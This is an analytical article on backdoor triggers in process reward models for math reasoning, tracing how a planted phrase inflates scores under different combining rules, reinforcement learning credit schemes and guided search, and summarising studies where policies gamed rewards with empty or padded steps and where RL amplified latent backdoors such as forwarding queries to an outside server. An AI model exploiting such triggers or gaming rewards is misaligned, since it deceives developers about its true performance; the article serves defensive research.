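The table applies the four rules to the coat problem's solution, whose steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 without a trigger. The third row adds a sixth step containing the trigger phrase and leaves the original five unchanged.

| | Minimum | Mean | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| Trigger in step 3, the wrong step | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
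| Trigger in an added step 6 | 0.30 | 0.715 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| Trigger in step 3, with carry-over | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

Using the minimum fully protects against the added step but does very little against a trigger in the incorrect step. Once step 3 scores 0.99, the lowest score is 0.6, at step 5, so the solution score doubles from 0.3 to 0.6. The solution score can rise only as far as the next-lowest step score, so a solution with several bad steps needs the phrase in all of them. If the PRM had also given step 4 a score of 0.3, a trigger in step 3 alone would have left the minimum at 0.3.

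When the step scores are multiplied, the trigger raises the solution's score by a factor of 0.99/0.3, or 3.3, however long the solution is. Multiplying by 0.99 is almost the same as multiplying by 1, so the triggered step barely changes the product, and deleting step 3 would also give 0.30. The effect on the mean shrinks as the solution gets longer. Raising one score from 0.3 to 0.99 adds 0.138 to the mean of five steps but only about 0.035 to the mean of twenty.

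The last-step rule looks the most exposed to an added line, which raises the score from 0.60 to 0.99. But this backdoor may be hard to plant in the PRMs for which people recommend the rule, because labels from continuations give 0 to the last step of any wrong solution. The attacker would need to insert false labels that contradict the answer key, or hope that the PRM learns to reward the phrase in solutions with right answers and then also rewards it in wrong ones.

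For some PRMs, the final step also matters when a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores. Zhang and colleagues found that for four open PRMs, including those from *Math-Shepherd* and Skywork, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. A trigger in the line that states the answer would raise the minimum in those cases. The share of such solutions was much lower for the two Qwen PRMs.

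These figures hold the untriggered scores fixed, except in the carry-over row, whereas a real PRM rescores everything from the edited step onwards. Zheng's experiment on deleted steps gives some idea of how much that matters. It removed one step from a solution, had the PRM rescore the shortened text, and put the result back among the 32 candidates. Removing a factor below 1 raises the product, so deletion should help a solution under that rule. The geometric mean, which is the kth root of the product, corrects for length and should react less. Across seven scoring models and two sets of problems, deletion changed the selected solution more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by 9.9 percentage points on average. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B the difference was only 1.3 points on one set and 2.0 on the other, too small to rule out chance. The average effect was in the direction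 the algebra predicts, but the algebra is a poor guide to its size in any one PRM.

### The effect of added steps

The third row of the table is a case of a general result in Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. Take a solution of k steps with mean score r, and append m steps with mean score u. The old scores sum to kr and the new ones to mu, so the new mean is (kr + mu)/(k + m). Subtracting r gives the change:

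(kr + mu)/(k + m) − r = m(u − r)/(k + m).

Adding steps raises the mean whenever they score above the existing average, and with enough of them the mean approaches their score, u, however bad the original solution was. In the coat problem, the original solution has k = 5 steps with a mean score of r = 0.66, and each triggered step scores u = 0.99. Adding one triggered step therefore raises the mean by 0.33/6, or 0.055. Adding four would raise it to 0.81, slightly higher than the mean when the phrase is inside the wrong step.

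Appending steps can't raise the minimum, because the new minimum is the lower of the old minimum and the lowest added score. It can't raise the product either, because no factor exceeds 1. But it can raise the geometric mean, which goes from 0.62 to 0.67 with the added step in the coat problem. The length correction that made Zheng's selections steadier under deletion therefore also lets padding raise a solution's score.

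The proof covers text added at the end of a solution, which cannot change the earlier scores if the PRM reads from left to right. A triggered step inserted earlier can raise the minimum if the trigger also raises the scores of later steps. For example, if the triggered line is inserted between steps 2 and 3 of the coat problem and raises every later score to 0.99, the minimum becomes 0.80, the same as if the phrase were in the incorrect step. A developer who relies on the minimum to neutralise padding is therefore also assuming that the trigger does not carry over to later steps.

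Padding a solution with redundant steps can raise its score even without a backdoor. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) derived the same formula for the mean and tested it on several unpoisoned PRMs with 4,687 solutions. They inserted steps that restated or rechecked earlier work without changing the answer. The score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B rose by more than a tenth in 47.6% of cases, compared with 1.9% for a PRM from the RLHFlow project. Scores from the *Math-Shepherd* PRM fell slightly on average, as the formula predicts for a model that rates restatements below the steps around them. In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) found that a mean-based reward rose to its maximum during training while accuracy fell, which did not happen with a reward based on the minimum.

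*EST-PRM* also tested inserting expressions of confidence such as "clearly" and "by definition", which resemble "as one readily checks" in the coat problem. These insertions raised the Qwen PRM's score by more than a tenth in 13.9% of cases and the RLHFlow PRM's in 2.8%. A clean PRM may therefore respond somewhat to such phrases, and an auditor has to separate a backdoor's effect from this ordinary response.

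### A search for edits that raise the scores of wrong answers

Shihab and Afrin then searched for such failures systematically. They edited correct solutions to grade-school word problems from GSM8K so that the final answer became wrong. An edit counted as an exploit if a program confirmed that the answer had changed from right to wrong and the solution score had still risen. The exploit's gain is the size of that increase.

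The edits came from five hand-written families:

- a confident conclusion with no justification;
- extra steps that appear to verify the wrong answer;
- formal mathematical language around the wrong answer;
- a silent change of the final number to a nearby one;
- repetition of the wrong answer.

Each family had five levels of strength, giving a grid of 25 cells. The search used MAP-Elites, a "quality-diversity" algorithm, which means it keeps the best edit found in each cell instead of only the best overall. The aim is to show how many kinds of weakness a PRM has. The search tried 45 edits on each solution under each combining rule.

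| PRM and problems | Exploits under the mean | Largest gain | Exploits under the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, GSM8K | 44 | 0.294 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, MATH-500 | 41 | 0.232 | 19 |
| RLHFlow PRM, GSM8K | 645 | 0.005 | 675 |

The largest gains in the table are under the mean. On GSM8K, the 44 exploits came from 107 solutions, and about 17% of the problems had at least one exploit. Many gains were tiny, and only 3.7% of problems had an exploit that raised the score by more than 0.1.

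In most of the strongest edits, several fluent checking steps followed a plausible wrong answer and raised the average step score. To test whether the false verification mattered, Shihab and Afrin ran a control with five kinds of plainer edits, all of which also corrupted the final number. The two kinds that added empty filler or restated the goal produced all 47 exploits in the control, so the padding did not have to be deceptive to raise the score. The three kinds that only damaged the working, for instance by dropping a step or swapping two numbers, produced none.

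The single exploit under the minimum is consistent with the proof, because most of these edits change the final answer as well as adding text, and rewriting the lowest-scoring step can raise the minimum. Exploits under the minimum were more common on MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. There were 19, but the largest gain was 0.020, less than a tenth of the largest gain under the mean.

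The RLHFlow PRM is an example of how a count of exploits can mislead. It had far more exploits than the Qwen PRM, and slightly more under the minimum than under the mean, but none under the mean raised the score by more than 0.005. If candidates' scores differed by a modest margin, nearly all of the exploits would be too small to change the ranking. Shihab and Afrin also tried a third PRM, from Skywork, but their software could not read its scores and returned only zeros. They excluded it because a robust PRM would have produced the same row of zeros.

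The result of 44 exploits against one also comes from a setup that the Qwen team does not use. Zhang and colleagues multiply this PRM's step scores, and padding the end of a solution cannot raise the product. The comparison is therefore good evidence about averaging step scores, but weaker evidence that the Qwen PRM is vulnerable as its developers use it.

### Repair by fine-tuning

Shihab and Afrin then tried to remove the weakness from the Qwen PRM by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, to score the discovered exploits lower. A new search against the repaired model found one exploit instead of 44, with a gain of 0.0012. When they trained the adapter on exploits from half of the problems and attacked the other half, the search again found one, with a gain of 0.0092. On MATH-500, the number of exploits fell from 41 to zero.

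The repair was less complete in a stricter experiment, which attacked the same 54 problems before and after the repair with equal budgets, and whose training objective also penalised drift on clean solutions. Before the repair, 8 of the 54 problems had an exploit. Afterwards, 2 to 4 did, depending on the random seed used for the repair. The largest gain fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, which is still more than half its original size.

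After the repair, the PRM ranked correct solutions above corrupted ones at least as well as before, and better by one measure. But its scores became less accurate as probabilities, because they rose for both correct and corrupted solutions. The benefit came from training on attacks, since training on clean examples alone changed nothing. Exploits found at random, or by trying every cell of the grid, worked at least as well for the repair as those from MAP-Elites.

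Every exploit used in the stricter repair came from the family of false verification steps, so the experiment could not show whether the repair works on other families. A test with new wording was also uninformative because the reworded edits rarely worked even on the original model. The base solutions were few and covered only mathematics, and people had chosen the edit types in advance. An attack that optimises the text, such as the token search by Tiwari and colleagues, might find weaknesses outside the grid.

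These limits matter more for a planted trigger than for padding. Nobody had poisoned the PRMs in this study, and padding is a broad weakness that many different edits can reveal. An attacker's phrase may work only in one exact form, and a repair that depends on known exploits cannot train against that phrase until a search finds it. Shihab and Afrin prove that repairing only some of the cells in their grid, however many, puts no limit on how severe the worst remaining weakness can be. In a simulation with 576 cells, repairing 96% of them still left a weakness 62% as severe as the original worst.

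## Tracing the trigger through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make the trigger phrase more likely only after the policy has written it and the PRM has scored it. The effect then depends on how the training rule turns one inflated step score into credit for each step.

### Whether the policy writes the phrase

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied PRM scores as a training reward. For each update, their policy wrote eight solutions to each of 64 problems, or 512 in all. If a phrase occurs in 0.1% of solutions, the chance that at least one of the 512 contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵¹², or about 40%, so the policy would probably write it within the first few updates. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used larger batches, with 8,192 solutions per update for their smaller models and 32,768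 for their larger ones.

The table gives the chance that the phrase appears at least once. The run length in the middle column matches that of Cheng and colleagues' runs on two of their three base models.

| Share of solutions with the phrase | One update of 512 | 500 updates of 512 | One update of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 92% | 28% |
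| 1 in 10 million | 0.005% | 2.5% | 0.3% |

An ordinary phrase such as "as one readily checks" could plausibly fall in the first two rows, although nobody has published emission rates for candidate triggers. The policy would produce a string of unrelated tokens far less often. If it assigned each of ten such tokens a probability of one in a thousand, it would write the full string once in 10³⁰ attempts.

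*SimHack* (2026) supports the link between batch size and discovery. In its experiments on programming tasks, sampling more solutions per problem could make reward hacking start earlier. Its explanation is that a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare behaviour, which training can then reinforce.

An attacker can plant the trigger most effectively with a phrase that is rare in honestly labelled flawed steps, but can exploit it only if the phrase is common in the policy's solutions. A phrase can meet both conditions if one model wrote the PRM's training data and another wrote the solutions the PRM later scores, as is normal for a PRM trained on PRM800K.

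The phrase also has to appear in a step whose score it can raise substantially. In the coat problem, it adds only 0.09 to step 1, which already scores 0.9, but 0.69 to step 3. A policy that reasons well gains little from the phrase, so training is most likely to reinforce it on hard problems. *SimHack* suggests a similar reason why teaching easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders did: the hard problems then come late and close together, when few fully correct solutions compete with the hacked ones.

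### A second route for rare strings

If the policy would never write the trigger string unprompted, the attacker has to introduce it another way, such as by poisoning the fine-tuning data or publishing the weights of a base model that already contains the backdoor. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that the planted behavior can start out very rare. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 on data that included examples of a model forwarding the user's question to an outside server. After fine-tuning, the models did this in at most 0.2% of answers. The team then ran reinforcement learning on clean data with an untampered reward for correct answers. Because the server returned correct answers, contacting it increased the models' reward, and they eventually did so on 40% to 98% of training problems.

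For Qwen3-8B, the measured rate of calls stayed at 0% for the first 144 updates and was close to 100% by update 300. A few calls must have occurred while the measured rate was still 0%, because the team could measure their advantage over other answers from about update 80. A developer who checked the model at update 100 would have seen almost no sign of the habit. But when the team planted the habit more weakly, 600 updates of the same training did not amplify it.

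These experiments involved a tool call rather than a phrase, and they did not use a PRM. The tool call also improved the answers, whereas a PRM trigger only raises their scores. In both cases, training can make a behaviour more common even if it starts out too rare to show up in a spot check, provided it increases the reward. An attacker using this route against a PRM would need access to both the PRM and the policy.

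### How fast the phrase spreads

The odds of a phrase with probability p are p/(1 − p). Suppose each update adds 0.1 to the natural logarithm of the odds. A phrase in 0.1% of solutions starts at log-odds of −6.9, and a phrase in half of them is at 0, so reaching 50% takes about 69 updates. The phrase stays below 1% for about the first 23 updates and below 10% for the first 47, then reaches 50% in only 22 more.

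In this model, a phrase's starting rate matters much less for its growth than for its discovery. A phrase that starts in 1 in 100,000 solutions takes about 115 updates to reach 50%, only 46 more than a phrase that starts in 1 in 1,000.

The constant increment is a generous assumption, because a phrase that rarely appears is rarely reinforced. In the simplest kind of policy-gradient training, the gain in log-odds is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the phrase appears. If the phrase gained 0.1 per update at 50%, it would gain 1/250 as much at 0.1%, and the climb would take about 2,500 updates, whereas Cheng and colleagues trained for at most 1,000.

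One of Lai and colleagues' runs allows a rough check. It began with a stronger planted habit, and the share of answers that contacted the server rose from 6.2% at update 32 to 93.8% at update 112, with readings of 15.6%, 28.1%, 53.1% and 81.2% in between. The log-odds rose by 0.05 to 0.08 per update throughout. Under the p(1 − p) rule, log-odds growth should have more than doubled in speed towards the middle, but it did not. The constant increment therefore fits this part of the climb better. The run had only 64 answers per update, too few to show how growth behaves below 1%.

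Many training methods also penalise the policy for drifting from the model it started as. With a penalty of strength β, the best achievable policy multiplies the odds of a phrase by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the extra reward that a solution gets for containing it. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.1. If the phrase adds 0.69 to a solution's reward, its log-odds can then rise by at most 6.9, which would raise its probability from 0.1% to about 50%. Cheng and colleagues set β to 0.001, so for the same extra reward the penalty puts no practical limit on the phrase's probability.

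OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents this kind of growth for an ordinary word. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to favour outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" over other outputs for the same task.

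Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt, and both words later appeared in many of the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5. A phrase rewarded by a PRM could also enter a later policy through fine-tuning data, before that policy is trained against the PRM. Nobody planted the preference for goblins, and the reward did not come from a PRM, but the case is good evidence that training can make a particular word more common because a reward happens to favour it. User complaints prompted the first investigation, since the habit had not shown up as a sharp change in a test score or training metric.

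### Summed rewards

Once the phrase is in play, the training rule decides how much credit each step gets. The usual choice, which *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes as standard for PRMs, is to credit a step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. For a solution of n steps, the return of step t is

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ.

Some versions give less weight to distant steps, but the calculations here weight all steps equally. Without a trigger, the five steps of the coat problem have returns of 3.3, 2.4, 1.6, 1.3 and 0.6. Putting the phrase in step 3 raises that step's score by 0.69. The returns of steps 1 to 3 each rise by 0.69, because each of those sums includes step 3's score. The returns of steps 4 and 5 don't change.

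Steps 1 and 2 thus get credit for leading up to the phrase. That is harmless here because both steps are sound, but training can also reinforce text that has no merit of its own. Lai and colleagues had their server attach a piece of insecure code to each correct answer. The model copied the code into its replies, although the code itself earned no reward. By the end of training, Qwen3-8B wrote insecure code on 72% of new programming prompts, up from 6%, even when it did not contact the server. The rate stayed at 2% in a control run without poisoned examples.

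Training reinforces a step according to its advantage, the amount by which its return exceeds a baseline typically based on other solutions. A correct five-step solution that scores 0.9 on every step totals 4.5, while the wrong solution with one trigger totals only 3.99. If the policy adds a sixth step containing the phrase, the wrong solution reaches 4.98 and overtakes the correct one, and each further step with the phrase adds another 0.99.

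A policy can also do this without a trigger. Two routine extra steps scoring 0.95 each would lift the untriggered wrong solution to 5.2. Gao and colleagues found this weakness in 2024 using an unpoisoned PRM. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with a reward of 5 for a correct answer plus the sum of the PRM's step scores. The policy learned to write strings of short, empty steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9. It then wrote steps of a single word or an emoji. Those scored only about 0.1 to 0.2, but each positive score still added to the sum. One solution in the paper received a return of 146, far more than the 5 available for a correct answer. After one pass through the data, accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, had fallen from 24.9% to 11.2%. Training with the answer reward alone raised it to 30.6%.

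Cheng and colleagues found that summed rewards failed even faster. They trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. With summed rewards, training collapsed at about update 25, both when the PRM was the only reward and when a tenth of the problems also had an answer check. By update 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had dropped to around 30%, below the 39.5% the model started with.

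The paper describes the resulting behaviour as thinking without solving. In one example, the policy answers a trigonometry problem with seven titled steps that state which identities to use but never substitute a number. The PRM scored planning steps higher than calculation steps, which are more likely to contain errors, so the policy wrote plans instead of calculating.

Neither paper tested a planted phrase. If its log-odds rose by 0.1 per update, a phrase that began in 0.1% of solutions would have reached only about 1.2% by update 25. The papers' timing suggests that by then the policy would already have learned an easier way to raise its reward, and the developer would probably have stopped the run. Summing rewards gives a trigger the largest reward, but it may also end training before a rare trigger can spread.

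### Crediting only the weakest step

To prevent the collapse, Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum, in a method they call PURE. Let w be the step with the lowest score. Every step up to and including w gets that lowest score as its return, and every later step gets zero:

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and Gₜ = 0 if t > w.

In the coat problem, w is step 3, so the returns are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0. With the phrase in step 3, the weakest step becomes step 5 and all five returns are 0.6. Adding more triggered steps at the end still has no effect, but writing the phrase into the remaining weak steps helps. With triggers in both step 3 and step 5, the minimum score is 0.7. To beat a correct solution that scores 0.9 throughout, the policy would need the phrase in all five steps.

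Step 3 contains the phrase but gains only 0.3, while steps 4 and 5 gain 0.6 each. This is because the example uses scores between 0 and 1, where a return of zero is worse than any score. The PRM in *Stop Summation* can give negative scores to wrong steps. If each score r in the example becomes 2r − 1, the returns without the phrase are −0.4 for steps 1 to 3 and zero afterwards, and the returns with it are 0.2 throughout. The triggered step then gains 0.6, and steps 4 and 5 gain 0.2 each. The range of the PRM's scores therefore changes which steps get the credit, so a developer who adopts the rule should check it.

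PURE's code also uses a smoothed minimum that gives most, but not all, of the weight to the lowest score. With the paper's settings and scores between 0 and 1, a trigger in step 3 gives the first step a return of 0.66 instead of 0.6, and 20 further triggered steps would raise it to 0.72. In practice, then, repeating the trigger still increases the return, but by far less than if the scores were summed.

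Using the minimum made training much more stable. Runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B lasted more than 200 updates. The PRM-based methods reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 as training on answers alone, with about 30% as many updates. The table compares the best saved version of each model.

| Reward, with the minimum rule where it includes a PRM | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.5% |
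| Answer check only | 48.3% |
| PRM only | 49.3% |
| PRM, plus an answer check on a tenth of problems | 53.3% |

The last row overstates the benefit of the answer checks for this model. Nearly all of the four-point lead over the PRM alone comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the two models differ by 0.6 points on average. But the mixture also led on the two other base models, by two and three points. Its clearer advantage was stability, since every run with the PRM alone eventually failed.

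On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that failure came at about update 270. The PRM's reward jumped while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The policy had stopped solving problems and was replying "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to their PRM scoring each step without access to later text, so a pleasantry counts as an acceptable step even if no solution follows. The minimum rule does not prevent this, because a one-step reply has only one score.

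Of all the published failures, this one most resembles a planted trigger. The policy found short pieces of text that the PRM overrated on any problem and wrote them in place of solutions. A policy could exploit a backdoored PRM in the same way, because a reply consisting only of the trigger phrase would score 0.99. But the unpoisoned PRM overrated a class of empty replies, so the policy could find one from many starting points, while an attacker's phrase may be the only text that works.

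In another failure, the policy changed what counted as a step. Cheng and colleagues' software splits solutions at double line breaks. When they calculated the baseline per step, it penalised longer solutions, so the policy left out the line breaks and wrote everything as a single long step. With a backdoored PRM, that would make the trigger more powerful, because one phrase anywhere in the text would set the score of the entire solution.

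If the PRM contains a backdoor, stable training also gives the trigger phrase time to spread. If each update raised the phrase's log-odds by 0.1, a phrase that starts in 0.1% of solutions would be in 99% of them by update 115, well within PURE's stable period. The real increment under the minimum could be larger or smaller, partly because many algorithms rescale rewards within each group of solutions.

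Growth can also be far more abrupt than this model predicts. In a separate experiment with doubled PRM rewards and answer checks on a tenth of the problems, training collapsed within five updates. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct. Cheng and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 50 updates, so someone inspecting only those copies could miss such a change entirely.

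Using the minimum for a whole solution, instead of for each step, has had a more mixed reception. In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues combined the PRM's scores into one score per solution, comparing the minimum, mean and maximum with their own weighted average. This score was only part of the reward, which also covered the answer and its format. The maximum barely improved accuracy, and the weighted average did best. The paper argues that taking the minimum does not fix reward hacking and can penalize a harmless detour. The maximum would also be the worst choice against a backdoor, since a single trigger anywhere would give the whole solution a score of 0.99.

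### Rewarding differences between steps

A developer can instead reward the change in score from one step to the next. Summing these changes cancels most of the terms, and the order of subtraction determines what remains. The policy therefore cannot increase its total reward without limit by adding steps.

Gao and colleagues' version, called Delta, subtracts the next step's score from the current one. The reward for step t is rₜ − rₜ₊₁, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets no reward from the PRM. For step 3 of the coat problem, the return is

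(r₃ − r₄) + r₄ = r₃.

Because of the same cancellation, the return of every step before the last equals that step's own score. A separate reward for the final answer is added, but it is zero here because the solution is wrong. The returns are therefore 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0. A trigger in step 3 raises that step's return from 0.3 to 0.99 and leaves the others unchanged. Repeating the phrase in later steps cannot raise the return of an earlier step, and a trigger in the last step leaves that step's return at 0.

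Delta stops the padding, but it does not protect against a trigger inside the solution. Step 3 gains 0.69, the same as under a sum. The rewards of all five steps add up to 0.9, the score of step 1, so an algorithm that credited every step with that total would not reward the trigger in step 3. Gao and colleagues instead credit each step with its own return, so training can still reinforce the phrase even though the total is bounded.

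Subtracting the previous score from the current one has a very different effect. If the reward for step t is rₜ − rₜ₋₁, with r₀ set to 0, the return is

Gₜ = rₙ − rₜ₋₁.

The coat problem then has returns of 0.6, −0.3, −0.2, 0.3 and −0.1. A trigger in step 3 leaves that step's return at −0.2, because r₃ cancels out. The trigger adds 0.69 to the reward at step 3 and subtracts the same amount at step 4, whose return falls from 0.3 to −0.39. A single trigger increases returns only if it is in the last step, where it raises rₙ from 0.6 to 0.99 and all five returns by 0.39. The cancellation is complete only if later rewards get full weight. If the algorithm multiplies each later reward by a discount γ, step 3's return rises by 0.69 × (1 − γ), which is small when γ is close to 1 but becomes the full 0.69 if the algorithm uses only immediate rewards.

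This order comes from the standard technique of potential-based reward shaping. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for reasoning, with a verifier's partial credit as the potential, and cites the guarantee that it does not change which policy is best. The guide calls PRMs a direct application of the technique, but this is true only if the developer uses differences between scores. Most methods add up the raw scores, which does not provide the guarantee. The guarantee also requires a fixed value after the last step, such as zero. With that change, rₙ also drops out, so a trigger in the last step earns nothing.

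*Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same order without a PRM. Its models write by filling in blanks over many rounds. The reward compares how often the model reaches the right answer when continuing from a later round with how often it does so from the start, so there is no learned grader to poison. When the team used a pretrained PRM as the reward instead, the average PRM score rose steadily during training while accuracy on MATH fell.

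Gao and colleagues also propose a simpler fix called Clip, which replaces each score with min(rₜ − η, 0) for a chosen threshold η. A step that scores at least η then gets zero, and a step that scores lower gets a penalty. With η at 0.7, the trigger removes step 3's penalty of 0.4, but it can't raise the step's reward above the zero that a sound step gets, and further copies add nothing.

Both fixes restored stable training. Accuracy on MATH was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both, versus 30.6% with the answer reward alone. In that experiment, adding the PRM to a reward that already checked the answer to every problem raised accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points. A developer with a complete answer key would therefore lose little accuracy by training without a PRM, and would avoid the risk of a backdoor in one.

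### The same rules with carry-over

With carry-over, the step scores become 0.9, 0.8, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.99. The table gives the returns of steps 1 to 5 under each rule.

| Rule | No trigger | Trigger in step 3 | Trigger with carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.3, 2.4, 1.6, 1.3, 0.6 | 3.99, 3.09, 2.29, 1.3, 0.6 | 4.67, 3.77, 2.97, 1.98, 0.99 |
| Minimum | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0, 0 |
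| Current minus next (Delta) | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7, 0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.99, 0.7, 0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.99, 0.99, 0 |
| Current minus previous | 0.6, −0.3, −0.2, 0.3, −0.1 | 0.6, −0.3, −0.2, −0.39, −0.1 | 0.99, 0.09, 0.19, 0, 0 |

When step scores are summed, carry-over roughly doubles the gain for steps 1 to 3, from 0.69 to 1.37. This rewards the policy for writing the phrase early, since every later step then scores 0.99. Delta keeps the effects separate, so step 3 still gains 0.69, and step 4 gains 0.29 because its own score is higher.

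With the minimum, steps 1 and 2 have returns of 0.8 and every later step gets zero, because step 2 is now the weakest. The return of step 3, which contains the trigger, falls from 0.3 to 0, so training could make the phrase less likely even though the solution as a whole looks much better. The smoothed minimum also lowers this return, from 0.32 to 0.24. But if scores are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the return of step 3 rises from −0.4 to 0. Whether PURE would reinforce or discourage such a trigger therefore depends partly on the choice of scale, which has nothing to do with security.

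Carry-over removes most of the protection that subtracting the previous score provides. The last step now scores 0.99 although it does not contain the phrase, so steps 1 to 3 each gain 0.39. The subtraction rule fails when carry-over lasts to the last step, which could happen if the PRM's labels are copied from the final answer. If the labels are instead computed from continuations, the effect should wear off before the last step of a wrong solution, and the trigger in step 3 would again earn nothing.

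## Tracing the trigger through PRM-guided search

Guided search can make a trigger phrase more common in the output the user receives, because it samples many candidates and keeps those the PRM scores highest. It does this without changing the policy or how often the policy writes the phrase. The size of the increase depends on when the search uses the PRM scores and whether it can later undo a choice.

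### When each procedure consults the PRM

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compares the main search procedures, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the policy and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the scorer.

- Best-of-N: the PRM influences a single decision, at the end, when the search picks the highest-scoring of N complete solutions.
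- Greedy step selection: the policy proposes several versions of the next step. The search keeps the version with the highest PRM score, discards the rest for good, and repeats this until it reaches an answer.
- Beam search: the search holds several partial solutions, or prefixes, at once. Their number is the width. The policy continues each prefix in several ways, the PRM scores all the results, and only the best survive to the next step.
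- Best-first search: the search keeps a list of every prefix it has not yet continued and always continues the one with the highest score. It can therefore return to an alternative it passed over earlier.
- Monte Carlo tree search: the search follows a path of steps that have done well so far, with some allowance for neglected ones, and adds new steps at the end. The policy then finishes the solution, and the search adds its score to the running average of every step on the path. In this version, the PRM scores only finished solutions.

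Beam search with a width of one is greedy selection. If each prefix has only one continuation, beam search discards nothing until the end and becomes best-of-N.

Across 23 sets of mathematics problems, best-of-8 was right 72.7% of the time when it ranked solutions by the score of their last step. Beam search reached about 72%, greedy selection from six candidates 71.6%, tree search 71.2% and best-first search only 46.0%. The tree searches also generated considerably more text. Scores near the end of a solution correlated at about 0.5 with the correctness of the answer, against 0.37 ten steps earlier, which would explain why using the PRM early did not help. With the one policy and one PRM tested, a developer would lose no accuracy by scoring only complete solutions. Whether the PRM scores partial solutions or only complete ones matters a good deal for a trigger.

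### How often a search meets the trigger

Suppose the policy puts the phrase in 1% of the steps it writes, and a greedy search draws 16 candidates for each step. The chance that at least one of the 16 contains the phrase is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 15%. Over ten steps the search draws 160 candidates, and the chance that at least one contains the phrase rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁶⁰, or 80%. The table gives this chance for other emission rates and search sizes.

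| Share of steps with the phrase | One ten-step solution | 16 candidates per step | 64 candidates per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 80% | 99.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 15% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

A greedy search selects the triggered step whenever it is among the candidates, unless another candidate also scores 0.99 or more. At an emission rate of 1%, the phrase would therefore appear in up to 80% of the solutions the search returns, compared with 9.6% of those the policy writes without search.

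The phrase does harm only if the step that contains it is flawed. If three in ten steps containing the phrase are flawed, the search encounters a flawed triggered step in 38% of ten-step solutions. Even then, a later step may correct the mistake. For example, after a greedy search has accepted the wrong tax in the coat problem, a candidate for step 4 might fix it.

Best-of-16 with ten-step solutions also draws 160 steps, so it has the same 80% chance of encountering the phrase, but it selects the triggered solution only if that solution has the highest overall score. In the coat problem, a greedy search prefers the wrong step 3, which scores 0.99, to a correct one that scores 0.9. Best-of-16 compares the entire wrong solution with a correct one that scores 0.9 on every step. Without carry-over, the correct solution scores higher under all four of the usual combining rules (mean, product,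 last step and minimum). With carry-over, the wrong solution scores higher under every rule except the minimum.

Some systems add up the PRM scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and choose the answer with the highest total, rather than returning the single highest-scoring solution. Khalifa and colleagues did this in most of their best-of-N experiments. One triggered solution can then add at most 0.99 to its answer's total, which several sound solutions together would easily exceed.

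### One trigger in a beam

A beam search of width 4 with 16 candidates generates four continuations for each of its four prefixes. Triggered candidates can fill the beam in a single step only if at least four of the 16 contain the trigger. At an emission rate of 1%, the probability of this is about 2 in 100,000. A single triggered prefix leaves three of the four places for ordinary candidates.

The outcome of the next step depends on carry-over. Without it, the PRM scores the four continuations of the triggered prefix on their merits. In the coat problem they would score around 0.7, and if at least four of the other 12 candidates score higher, the search drops all four continuations. With carry-over, all four score 0.99 and take all four places in the beam, so every remaining prefix contains the flawed step. A single trigger has then filled the beam in two steps, and the chance that one appears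 early enough to do so in a ten-step search is 76%.

This calculation assumes that the search ranks prefixes by the score of their latest step. The takeover can still occur if the search ranks them by mean score. After four steps of the coat problem, the triggered prefix has a mean of 0.92, compared with 0.875 for a prefix with the same first two steps and sound later steps scored at 0.9. Ranking by minimum score would tie the two at 0.8, the score of their shared step 2.

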